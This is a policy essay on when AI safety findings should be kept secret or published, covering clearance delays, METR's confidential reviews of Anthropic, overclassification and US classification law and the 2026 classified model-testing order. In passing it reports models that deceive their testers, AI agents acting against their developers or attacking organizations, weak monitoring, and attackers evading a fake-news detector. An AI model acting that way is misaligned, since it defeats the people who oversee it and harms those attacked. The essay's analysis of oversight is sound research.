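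Secrecy about a software flaw is usually worth keeping only while someone is writing the patch. It should end sooner if other people are finding the same flaw, or if operators can protect themselves without the details. A general warning can come before the technical report, as happened by accident with PHP. Secret government networks are an exception because their owners can repair them privately.

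In biology, secrecy about methods and sequences can be justified for years if no countermeasure exists. Laboratories that watch for outbreaks still need some of those details, so governments should decide who may see them before the next dispute.

Most remedies for AI-generated persuasion are partial. University of Washington researchers built Grover, a model that writes fake news, partly to help others detect such articles. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that an attacker can run the detector first and publish only the articles it misses. Those are harder to catch unless defenders retrain the detector on them. Large platforms employ AI researchers who might discover the same methods on their own, while small-time fraudsters probably wouldn't, so it makes sense to withhold a tool that writes effective scams but publish evidence of how well it works. A bank that learns how convincing fake voices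 are can stop accepting a voice as proof of identity. Telling everybody to be suspicious is less useful, because people may start to distrust true information too.

**Loss of control.** The danger may come from a developer who doesn't know that a training method produces a deceptive or uncontrollable model. Shevlane and Dafoe discuss such accidents briefly and note that the main remedy is to fix the technology itself. Keeping the finding secret doesn't stop other developers from using the method and running into the same problem. In the worked comparison's terms, q is close to 1, so publication is better once it protects more than the 5% who would have heard anyway.

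If a published safety finding also explained how to build a more capable model, a developer in a hurry might use that part and ignore the warning. Researchers could withhold those instructions and still tell other developers what went wrong and how to test for it.

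## What secrecy does to the quality of safety research

A safety warning helps other developers only if it is correct. Suppose researchers in a classified program find that a standard test for deception doesn't work on their newest model. They may be wrong, perhaps because of a bug in the test software. Their chance of finding out depends on who is allowed to work on the result or check it. If they are right, other researchers still need to hear about the problem before they can build a better test.

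### Who may work on it

A security clearance generally requires US citizenship. Under Executive Order 12968 of 1995, an agency may give a noncitizen with special expertise limited access for a particular project, but only to information the government would release to that person's country. In practice, a Chinese citizen would get no access, even after ten years as a US permanent resident.

Figures on AI researchers' citizenship are scarce, so analysts often use the country of a person's first degree instead. MacroPolo, the Paulson Institute's think tank, did this for researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2022, a leading AI conference. Among those working at American institutions, 38% had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States, so about 63% had taken it abroad. Some of them have since become citizens, so the share who couldn't get a clearance is smaller, and the sample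 covers all kinds of AI research, not only safety. But the figure fits the senior researcher's statement to Harris and Harris that well over half of the researchers at leading American labs were born abroad.

Citizens have to wait. Published waiting times differ a lot because they cover different people and different parts of the process.

| What the figure covers | Top Secret | Secret |
|---|---|---|
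| Defense Department industry applicants, whole process, average of all cases | 243 days | 197 days |
| Whole government, whole process, first quarter of fiscal 2026 | 205 days | 104 days, later restated as 92 |
| Background investigation only, fastest 90% of cases | 60 days | 40 days |

The first row comes from ClearanceJobs, a recruitment and news site for workers with security clearances. The second comes from a job-board article by Jones, in *DCSA Processing Times*, and the third from the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics*. The first row is the most relevant to an AI company's staff. More than half of the 243 days comes after the investigation, while officials decide whether to approve the applicant.

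Even these figures are rough. According to *What DCSA Actually Does*, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in December 2025 that 86% of agencies' data on vetting times were inaccurate, a third of them by more than 20%.

An eight-month wait for a clearance is very long in AI research. An Anthropic engineer who applied for a Top Secret clearance on April 7, the day the company announced Mythos Preview, could expect to receive it around December 6. By then the company had moved on to Mythos 5.2. Secrecy might also keep a rival from reproducing a finding about an unreleased model for about eight months, so some of the people who could best use the finding might not see it until the rival had reproduced it.

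The government can shorten the wait. The Performance Accountability Council estimates that about 80% of people in vetting can start work on a preliminary decision, although only about half of agencies supplied data last quarter. Starting work also doesn't necessarily bring access to classified information. Clearing experts in advance, as CNAS recommends, would help more. But an agency can do that only for citizens it already knows it will need, and the person who spots a flaw in a safety test may be a graduate student it hadn't thought to clear.

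### Who may check it

Suppose each competent reader has a 10% chance of noticing a particular mistake. Five readers working independently would have about a 41% chance of catching it, and 30 readers about a 96% chance. Thirty colleagues who trained together and use the same software would do worse than that, because they would tend to miss the same things. A secret program therefore needs many independent reviewers.

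The American nuclear weapons program reviews its secret work better than critics of secrecy usually admit. Two competing laboratories, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, design the explosive parts of the weapons and review each other's work. Every year, their directors and the director of Sandia, which handles much of the engineering, must assess the safety and reliability of the weapons. The law requires each director to have a "red team" of experts challenge the assessment.

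Outsiders with security clearances also review the research. In 2006 JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists who advise the government, reviewed the laboratories' secret work on how plutonium ages and agreed that the plutonium in most of the weapons should last at least 100 years. The government published a summary of the review. The program also has a strong safety record. American nuclear weapons have been in dozens of serious accidents, including fires and plane crashes, and none has caused a nuclear explosion.

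Luck probably contributed to that record, and the reviewers couldn't always get anyone to act. Eric Schlosser recounts in *Command and Control* (2013) that Sandia's managers warned in 1974 that some older weapons might not be safe in a fire or crash, and urged the government to refit or retire them. The Air Force objected to the cost. It kept one of the missiles that worried Sandia on alert bombers until 1990, after Congress and the newspapers took up the problem. That year, a panel of cleared physicists led by Sidney Drell also told Congress that the risk of an accidental nuclear detonation was higher than experts had believed for some warheads. The internal experts had done good research, but few outsiders knew enough to press the Air Force.

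AI safety research would be harder to review in secret than nuclear weapons research. Weapons scientists have well-tested physics and the results of more than 1,000 American nuclear tests, so a small group can often settle a disagreement by calculation. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of the independent evaluator METR points out that AI researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might escape human control. She wants METR to publish as much of its evidence as possible so that outside scientists don't have to trust its judgment on hard questions. She argues that it is also difficult to tell a tough evaluator from a friendly one without that evidence.

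### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic are probably the best available evidence on how confidential access affects AI safety research. Like classification, Anthropic's secrecy divides people who have seen the evidence from people who haven't.

Confidential access can improve a report. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe from automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which drew on unpublished material, found that the argument didn't adequately support this conclusion. By May, METR (2026) had updated its review and expected Anthropic to change the public report accordingly.

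Anthropic claimed in its August report that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using the report's internal version. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. After reading examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

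A careful reader of the public report would probably have trusted the monitoring too much. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it removed nothing, so the public at least learned of the weakness. Other developers still lacked the examples, which would have been more useful to anyone building a better monitor. In a classified program, the reviewers would have needed the government's permission to publish their verdict.

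METR had much more access when it studied how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Its staff spent eleven weeks on the study, working the equivalent of two and a half full-time jobs, and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

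Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's released models could argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. Scores for unreleased models rule that out. An academic without those scores could have reasoned well and still reached the wrong conclusion. This is a good argument for accepting confidentiality, or even a clearance, when it is the only way to see the data.

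METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. Additional readers help most when evidence is ambiguous, and much of what Anthropic removed was open to several interpretations. METR and Anthropic researchers were themselves quite uncertain about it.

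The study also depended on Anthropic's goodwill. Bot Mutiny reports that, before METR had reached any conclusion, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. A scientist whose clearance depends on an agency has a similar reason to soften criticism of that agency's work.

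A summary can mislead without containing anything false. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that its research had sped up considerably thanks to AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Somebody who read only that sentence might have guessed 1.3, but the central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

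Some confidential reviews leave readers less dependent on the reviewer. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on the danger that AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers. METR could say in the report that, apart from any redactions it noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

### Overclassification

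After a result passes review, an official in a classified program has to decide how much of it to keep secret. The report on the failed deception test might contain a working method for fooling the test, a description of how the test failed, and a recommendation to stop relying on it. Only the method clearly helps an attacker, but an official in a hurry may mark the whole report secret.

Official inquiries have criticized excessive secrecy for decades. In 1997 a commission chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan concluded that the government kept too many secrets and would protect the important ones better if it had fewer. The 9/11 Commission wrote in 2004 that security rules "nurture overclassification and excessive compartmentation". It said officials risked punishment for sharing information and got little reward for it, while nobody was held accountable for the long-term harm of too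 much secrecy. In a 2022 letter to two senators, Avril Haines, then director of national intelligence, agreed that "deficiencies in the current classification system undermine our national security" by slowing the sharing of information.

People often quote percentages for overclassification, but these are mostly guesses by experienced officials:

- Rodney McDaniel, who had been executive secretary of the National Security Council, thought only about 10% of classification protected legitimate secrets. The Moynihan Commission quoted him.
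- Carol Haave, a senior Pentagon security official, put overclassification at about 50% when a House subcommittee asked her in 2004.
- Thomas Kean, who chaired the 9/11 Commission, said that three-quarters of the classified material he read shouldn't have been classified.

None of them had drawn a random sample of documents. A 2010 law required inspectors general to examine overclassification more systematically, and in 2013 the Defense Department's inspector general found some overclassified documents but didn't think they had hidden a significant amount of information. The law asked inspectors mainly to check whether officials were following the classification rules, so they could easily miss a rule that required too much secrecy. Nobody has a reliable figure for the share of documents that are overclassified, and no figure exists for AI safety findings. The incentive the 9/11 Commission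 described would apply to those findings too, and an official who knows little about AI would have particular trouble telling a dangerous detail from a harmless one.

### Who may build on it

AI companies already make it hard for outsiders to build on their work. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI tightened their publication rules from about 2022. A former OpenAI employee recalled policy, communications and legal staff searching papers for anything unflattering. Most comments from outside the research team were about appearances rather than rigor, and the process influenced which projects people were willing to start. If a researcher drops a project for that reason, outsiders never learn of it and so can't ask about it.

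Outside researchers who rely on published tests may also end up studying models under safer conditions than the ones companies use internally. Alan Chan of GovAI, an AI policy think tank, told reporters in September that companies often run models internally without the safeguards they use on public versions (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). Chan suspected that the tests published before a release hadn't represented how the companies actually used the models.

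Companies learn from one another mainly through what they publish. Researchers at AI companies read their rivals' papers and risk reports for practical ideas about alignment training and monitoring, but these rarely contain enough detail to copy. According to Cotra, sharing detailed information privately with a competitor is socially and legally difficult, and attempts at a private exchange between labs have had trouble. These difficulties would make it hard for a private channel between cleared laboratories to replace publication. A government could remove some of the legal obstacles, but the companies would still be competitors.

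Independent researchers have the opposite problem, because they publish their methods but often never hear how those methods performed at companies. In *The Missing Feedback Loop in AI Safety Research*, Necula (2026) asks companies to report routinely what they find when they try outside methods on their own models. Vladimir Necula is relatively new to the field and is giving a personal view, but the difficulty is easy to see. If an academic develops a lie detector that works well on a small open model, and a company finds that it fails on an unreleased model but tells nobody, the academic may spend two more years improving a method that the company has already abandoned.

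Open-weight models are a partial substitute, since an academic can test a method on a fairly capable one without asking permission. But a method that works on an open model won't necessarily work on a company's latest one, which may have been trained differently. Outsiders have even less information now that CAISI has stopped publishing its model evaluations.

Necula's proposal would require a company to reveal little. The company could say that a lie detector failed, and roughly how badly, without releasing the model or explaining how it was trained. An attacker could learn from some of these reports which monitor to avoid, so the company could delay those reports until it had a replacement. If the government classified the same test, an official would have to approve even the one-sentence answer, and the academic might not be allowed to know that anyone had run the test.

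## What US law lets the government classify

Executive Order 13526 covers only information that the government owns, controls, produced or commissioned. Whether an official could lawfully classify the result of an AI model's failed lie-detector test therefore depends mostly on who ran the test and who paid for it. The result qualifies if CAISI ran the test, but not if Anthropic ran it on its own model with its own money, even if the result was alarming.

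The order doesn't define "control", so it's unclear what happens when a company sends its results to an agency. An official could argue that the agency's copy is now under government control and classify it, along with any report based on it. But it would be a stretch to say that the agency could then forbid the company to publish the original.

The order exempts basic research that has no clear link to national security, but this exemption protects less AI research than it seems to. Much alignment research is applied, and an official could say that research on controlling a model capable of attacking power grids is clearly related to national security. Private researchers are protected mainly by the ownership rule.

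Officials who knowingly break these rules can face sanctions, and the director of the Information Security Oversight Office must report violations to the officials' agency. But the order creates no rights that a company could enforce in court, so a company would have to rely on the Constitution or a statute.

### Nuclear data that is "born secret"

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 is the main exception to the ownership rule. It covers "Restricted Data", meaning data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of materials such as plutonium, and the use of those materials to produce energy. Such data is classified as soon as someone works it out, even at home and without government money, unless officials have declassified it.

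The government has used the act to classify technology developed by private companies. Secrecy News, a newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), has reported two cases. One is SILEX, a method of enriching uranium. The other is some of KMS Fusion's laser technology, which a former head of the Energy Department's classification office recalled that officials had classified in the early 1970s. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission told "any person" who demonstrated a new way of separating isotopes to notify it and receive guidance on secrecy.

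The best-known court case is *United States v. Progressive* (1979). The journalist Howard Morland had figured out how a hydrogen bomb works by interviewing scientists and Energy Department employees. The government asked a federal court in Wisconsin to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing his article. The government admitted that much of the information was public but argued that nobody had disclosed certain concepts together before. Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction with some reluctance.

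The injunction silenced one writer, but another amateur rediscovered much of the same information, and a small newspaper called the *Press Connection* published a letter containing it about six months later. The government dropped its case, and the magazine printed the article. No appeals court ruled on the born-secret rule, and Warren's decision doesn't bind other judges.

### Testing a model for nuclear knowledge

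*AI "Born Secret"?*, by Zhang and Henderson of Princeton University, applies the Atomic Energy Act to AI. They think a model that explained how to build a nuclear weapon might well be communicating Restricted Data, even if it had assembled the answer from public sources, as Morland did. If they are right, a model could create Restricted Data without having been trained on any.

A company that runs a model on its own servers can filter the answers, so perhaps only the answers would be secret. Filtering is rarely practical for an open-weight model, so Zhang and Henderson think the weights themselves, or the part that stores the nuclear information, might be born secret. Releasing the model could then break the law.

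Suppose a university researcher without a clearance asks an open model for a weapon design and gets a detailed answer. The researcher probably can't tell whether it is correct. If it is, the transcript may be Restricted Data, and the government could seek an injunction to keep it out of a paper. An official who knows the correct design can't confirm the answer without revealing a secret.

The criminal penalties apply only if someone who has the data intends to injure the United States or has reason to believe that the data will be used to do so. A researcher who quietly reported the answer to the Energy Department would be hard to convict. A company that released the model might face more legal risk. In Zhang and Henderson's reading, Warren inferred the magazine's "reason to believe" from the danger of the article, and they suggest that a company's public warnings about nuclear risk could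 count against it. If a court accepted this untested theory, it could discourage developers from running the test, because they might be legally safer without the results.

Developers have dealt with the problem in different ways. OpenAI tested its o1 model in 2024 without classified information or Restricted Data, and acknowledged that it therefore couldn't fully assess some steps in making a weapon. Anthropic says in *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* that it partnered with the National Nuclear Security Administration because weapons information is sensitive. Zhang and Henderson point out that such private arrangements might work for a few large companies but not for many small ones. They want the government to publish thresholds and a clear procedure for getting a model tested.

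The act covers only nuclear data. It doesn't classify a privately discovered recipe for a pathogen or a private finding about how models deceive their testers.

### Patents, contracts and clearances

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 also applies to private work, but only when an inventor applies for a patent. The Patent Office refers sensitive applications to defense and other agencies. If an agency thinks disclosure would harm national security, the office withholds the patent and issues a secrecy order. According to FAS's *Invention Secrecy*, an application can be put under a secrecy order even when a private person owns the whole invention and had no government support.

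In *Your patent sucks*, patent attorney Hansen (2026) counts 6,543 secrecy orders in effect, compared with the 5,081 that Aftergood (2009) reported. Patent Office statistics in FAS's *Invention Secrecy Activity* show 356 new orders in fiscal 2024, nearly three times as many as the year before. Of these, 145 were export-control orders, the mildest type, which still allow some disclosure for business purposes. Another 94 required inventors to treat their applications as classified.

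An order lasts a year, but agencies can keep renewing it (Federal Register, 2025). Hansen puts the penalty for disclosure at up to $10,000 and two years in prison. Inventors can seek compensation but may struggle to prove what an invention was worth if they were never allowed to sell it. Two inventors who sued the Air Force settled for $63,000 in 2015.

This law probably matters little to AI safety research. Hansen says most orders concern technology developed with the government, and only 18 in fiscal 2025 went to private inventors without government ties. A laboratory that wants to publish an alignment method can avoid the law by not applying for a patent.

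Contracts and clearances matter more, because people can agree to restrictions that the government couldn't otherwise impose. A company that accepts a classified contract must protect the work it does under it. Under Executive Order 13526, a contractor or grantee who produces something that seems to need classification must protect it and send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. Agencies can also restrict unclassified work. The Congressional Research Service's *“Sensitive But Unclassified” Information and Other Controls* lists restrictive contract clauses among the controls that spread after the September 2001 attacks.

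Courts enforce these agreements firmly. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for the review he had agreed to. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take his profits, even though the government didn't claim in the case that the book contained secrets. An alignment researcher who accepts a clearance to see one set of test results should check whether the agreement requires review of later papers. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* reports that the NSA is considering requiring clearances for sensitive AI cryptography work. That would bring more private researchers under such agreements.

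### Could Congress classify private AI research?

Congress could try to extend the born-secret rule to AI. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines whether such a law would survive in court. Mark and Scher both call research classification a sound policy, so their doubts about its legality deserve particular attention.

They find no existing law that would let an agency classify private AI research. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear permission from Congress before an agency settles a question of great economic or political importance. In 2024, it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of their own powers. A president might try the Defense Production Act, which the Biden administration relied on for its AI order, but Congress wrote that act to secure supplies for national defense, not to suppress papers.

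Even a clear new statute would have to satisfy the First Amendment. Courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which are government orders that forbid speech before it happens, and have presumed them unconstitutional since *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). In 1971 the government tried to stop *The New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. The government lost because it couldn't justify an injunction, and the "secret" marking didn't by itself bind the newspaper.

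Under the test Mark and Scher take from that case, the government would have to show that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". The phrase comes from Justice Potter Stewart's concurring opinion, not the opinion of the whole Court, so a later Court could choose a weaker test.

The hydrogen bomb article described a weapon of proven power. Mark and Scher wrote in 2025 that nobody had demonstrated comparable destruction by AI. The government now has somewhat better evidence of danger, because OpenAI's agents attacked other organizations in July 2026, but it would still have to connect the harm to a particular publication. A working attack on unpatched power station software might meet the test for a few weeks, but a paper on training models to be honest almost certainly wouldn't.

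Mark and Scher think a law requiring developers to get a license before releasing a model would have a better chance of surviving in court. Courts have accepted licensing schemes that affect speech if the standards are clear, officials decide promptly, applicants can go to court, and the government has to justify a refusal. Judges would be even more lenient if the licensing tests concerned a model's conduct rather than the ideas in its answers.

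A ban on particular text, such as instructions for a biological weapon, would face stricter review, but courts could uphold it. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let Congress prohibit even training designated terrorist groups in peaceful dispute resolution, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent.

A licensing agency would also have trouble writing rules fast enough. Mark and Scher estimate that a major rule may need two White House reviews of up to 90 days each, with 30 to 60 days of public comment in between. By then developers may have replaced the models that prompted the rule, so Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt the agency from much of this procedure.

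How far the First Amendment protects software is less certain. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department treated it as a weapon and required a license to export it, so he sued. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states ruled 2–1 that his source code, the version programmers write and read, was speech and that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint.

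The court then withdrew that opinion to rehear the case with more judges. The government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, and a judge dismissed the case in 2003. People still cite *Bernstein* for the principle that code is speech, but the 1999 ruling isn't binding anywhere. Other appeals courts have since given source code some protection as speech while allowing the government to regulate what the code does.

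Mark and Scher reason that training algorithms are probably protected as speech, because engineers write them and discuss them with one another, but that model weights probably aren't, because they are machine instructions that people can't read as ideas. If they are right, the government could restrict the release of a dangerous model much more easily than a paper on how to align it.

| Legal question | Status |
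|---|---|
| Can the government classify research it owns or commissions? | Settled: yes, if the research meets the order's other conditions |
| Can it enforce a secrecy agreement that someone signed? | Largely settled: yes |
| Does a "secret" marking alone stop a newspaper from publishing? | Settled: no |
| Does the born-secret rule apply to an answer that an AI model worked out? | Untested |
| Are model weights speech? | Untested |
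| Can Congress make private alignment research secret? | Untested, and doubtful under the Pentagon Papers test |

### Agreements and requests

The government has mostly avoided these questions by asking for secrecy instead of ordering it. The testing terms of Executive Order 14409 are voluntary. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the Trump administration asked companies to pause some cryptography work and has "rejected or pulled back several models". He compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* (2026) describes the NSA's authority to impose restrictions as unclear. The security researcher Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, says his understanding is that the experts who know the cryptographic findings have promised to keep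 quiet. They risk losing access to the most important news in their field if they talk.

Courts can review such an arrangement only if somebody sues. A company that has agreed to it rarely has a reason to sue, and may also want government contracts or export licenses. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not threaten private companies to make them suppress other people's speech. Officials may still make requests without threats, however, and a company that felt threatened would have to prove that a threat was made.

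Outsiders have even less chance in court. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), people sued, claiming that federal officials had pressured social media companies to remove their posts. The Supreme Court ruled that they lacked standing because they hadn't shown that the officials were likely to harm them again. A software maintainer who never learns that a finding was withheld couldn't begin such a case.

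Someone who requests a classified document under the Freedom of Information Act and is refused can ask a judge whether officials classified it properly. But if a company keeps a finding in its own files because the government asked it to, there may be no government record to request.

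## The US government's secret model evaluations since June 2026

In June 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to create a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. Officials have also refused to publish the rules for companies that submit models, although the order didn't classify those rules. A nonprofit group has sued to see some of the government's records of how it tests models. Officials have continued to publish reports on Chinese models, though.

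### CAISI's tests before the order

CAISI tests models that companies provide voluntarily, often before release. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with its predecessor, the AI Safety Institute, in 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on May 5, 2026, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement by CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the two older agreements continued in updated form, so five companies were taking part. Developers often supplied versions with weakened safeguards or none, which let testers see the most a model could do. The agreements also allowed tests in classified settings.

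By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that companies hadn't released. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) later described these as published, but the public had seen very few. NIST's website has at least five reports on particular models from before June. Two describe tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 that NIST ran with the British institute in late 2024. The other three, on Chinese models, are NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* and *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*.

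The count of five public reports may be low, since one of NIST's own lists omits the Kimi report, but even ten would be less than a quarter of the evaluations. CAISI had apparently gone about a year and a half without publishing a report devoted to an American model. It didn't have to publish one, because the original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI didn't provide for public results (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Defenders therefore lost much less in June than they would have if the government had been publishing all 40 or so evaluations.

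### How Mythos led to the order

The administration had spent its first year dismantling President Biden's AI safety measures, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). One was an order asking developers to carry out safety evaluations. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, made the administration's opposition to such measures much harder to maintain.

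The British institute published its own test of the model, Claude Mythos Preview, which solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises that no model could complete before April 2025. AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) summarizes the results, including those from "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of its 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

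In May the White House prepared an order that would have given the government 90 days with such models. Trump called off the signing hours beforehand because he didn't want to endanger the American lead over China. The version he signed on June 2 allows 30 days. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* reports that his adviser David Sacks, who had reportedly fought the earlier draft, called the shorter period "a game changer" because companies could now take part without delaying their releases.

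### What Executive Order 14409 requires

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave three agencies 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for measuring models' cyber abilities. The agencies are the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. They also had to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order assigns "such a determination" to the NSA director, who must consult several other officials.

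That phrase most naturally refers to setting the threshold. The order doesn't clearly assign the decision about each model, although most commentators assume the NSA director makes it too. The benchmark covers only cyber abilities, so a finding that a model can help make a pathogen or deceive its testers falls outside it.

Under the order, the agencies are to share their assessments "with AI developers and researchers as appropriate". It neither requires nor forbids publication, and it doesn't specify who decides what is appropriate. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote in a letter that the order gives this decision to the NSA director (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). That probably stretches the wording, but in practice the NSA may well make the final decision about sharing results from a classified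 test that it helps to run.

The order separately calls for a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who will receive it early. The government's 30 days come before the developer releases the model to the other trusted partners, so a power company chosen as a partner could get a new model a month after the NSA does. Breaking Defense instead describes the 30 days as a period before publication in which both the government and the partners have the model.

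This part of the order doesn't authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance of models, but the government keeps its other powers, such as the export controls it used against Anthropic ten days later. When Semafor reported that the White House had asked OpenAI to limit its next model, it called the new reviews "nominally voluntary".

Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, told developers that they can decline the program but not the label. He is right that the order gives a company no way to contest the label. But the order attaches no penalty to it, and the NSA can't test an unreleased model it doesn't have.

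### The reported halt on publication

A week after the signing, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* notes that the newspaper relied on unnamed sources. CAISI would continue testing models and working with other agencies. Some officials complained that the order was giving a new group work that CAISI already did.

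The instruction isn't in the order, which never mentions CAISI and gives NIST's director only a consulting role. Officials could therefore reverse the instruction without amending the order or declassifying the benchmark. On June 30, Budd asked them to do roughly that by leaving CAISI free to publish its research "to the extent possible".

CAISI published *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) on July 17 and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on July 23. An item on another Chinese model, GLM-5.3, followed. In early December, NIST's public list still contained no new report devoted to an American model.

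The Associated Press was therefore too broad when it reported on November 8 that the center "has stopped publishing its research" (ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026)). CAISI also still publishes guidance. On November 24, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on a draft about measuring "uplift", or how much AI improves people's ability to do something. "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the administration's name for AI.

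The reports on Chinese models have become less complete, however. In an August letter to the commerce secretary, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, cited reports that CAISI had stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship. Under the administration's AI Action Plan, CAISI was supposed to publish such results "as appropriate". NIST's summary of the GLM-5.2 findings doesn't mention censorship. Withholding censorship results would keep nothing from Beijing, since anyone can download the model and ask it political questions.

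A small budget and changes in leadership may also help explain why CAISI publishes so little. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In April the administration removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. According to Quartz (2026), CAISI removed the details of its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website. By November the administration had renamed the center the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff now reported informally to a White House office. Critics fear that this will let politicians soften the center's findings, though others think it could bring the center more money and influence.

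### The unpublished framework and the lawsuit

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by the August 1 deadline, a White House official told Semafor. On August 4 officials briefed companies on it but wouldn't say whether they planned to publish it. Companies that weren't at the meeting would have to decide whether to join the program without seeing its terms. Those taking part include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia, according to an article excerpted by the AI Now Institute.

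Later that month the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but didn't say which companies were participating (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). On September 10, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still secret.

By then, the nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued federal agencies under the Freedom of Information Act, as Hale (2026) reported on September 3 in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. The government responded quickly with 132 mostly blank pages, which Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, joked might be the policy. It had redacted nearly everything of interest.

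The two sides agreed in September on producing records. But around the end of October, Cairncross's office told the group in writing that it would not release key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. No public version of the framework has appeared since.

The refusal would be easier to defend if the framework were classified, but the order describes only the benchmarking process as classified. A document about the framework could still contain classified passages. To withhold the rest, officials would have to rely on another exemption, such as the one for internal deliberations. That exemption can protect drafts and advice, but courts generally don't let an agency use it to hide a policy it has adopted.

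| Part of the program | Status | What outsiders have seen |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber benchmark and threshold | Classified | Little more than their existence |
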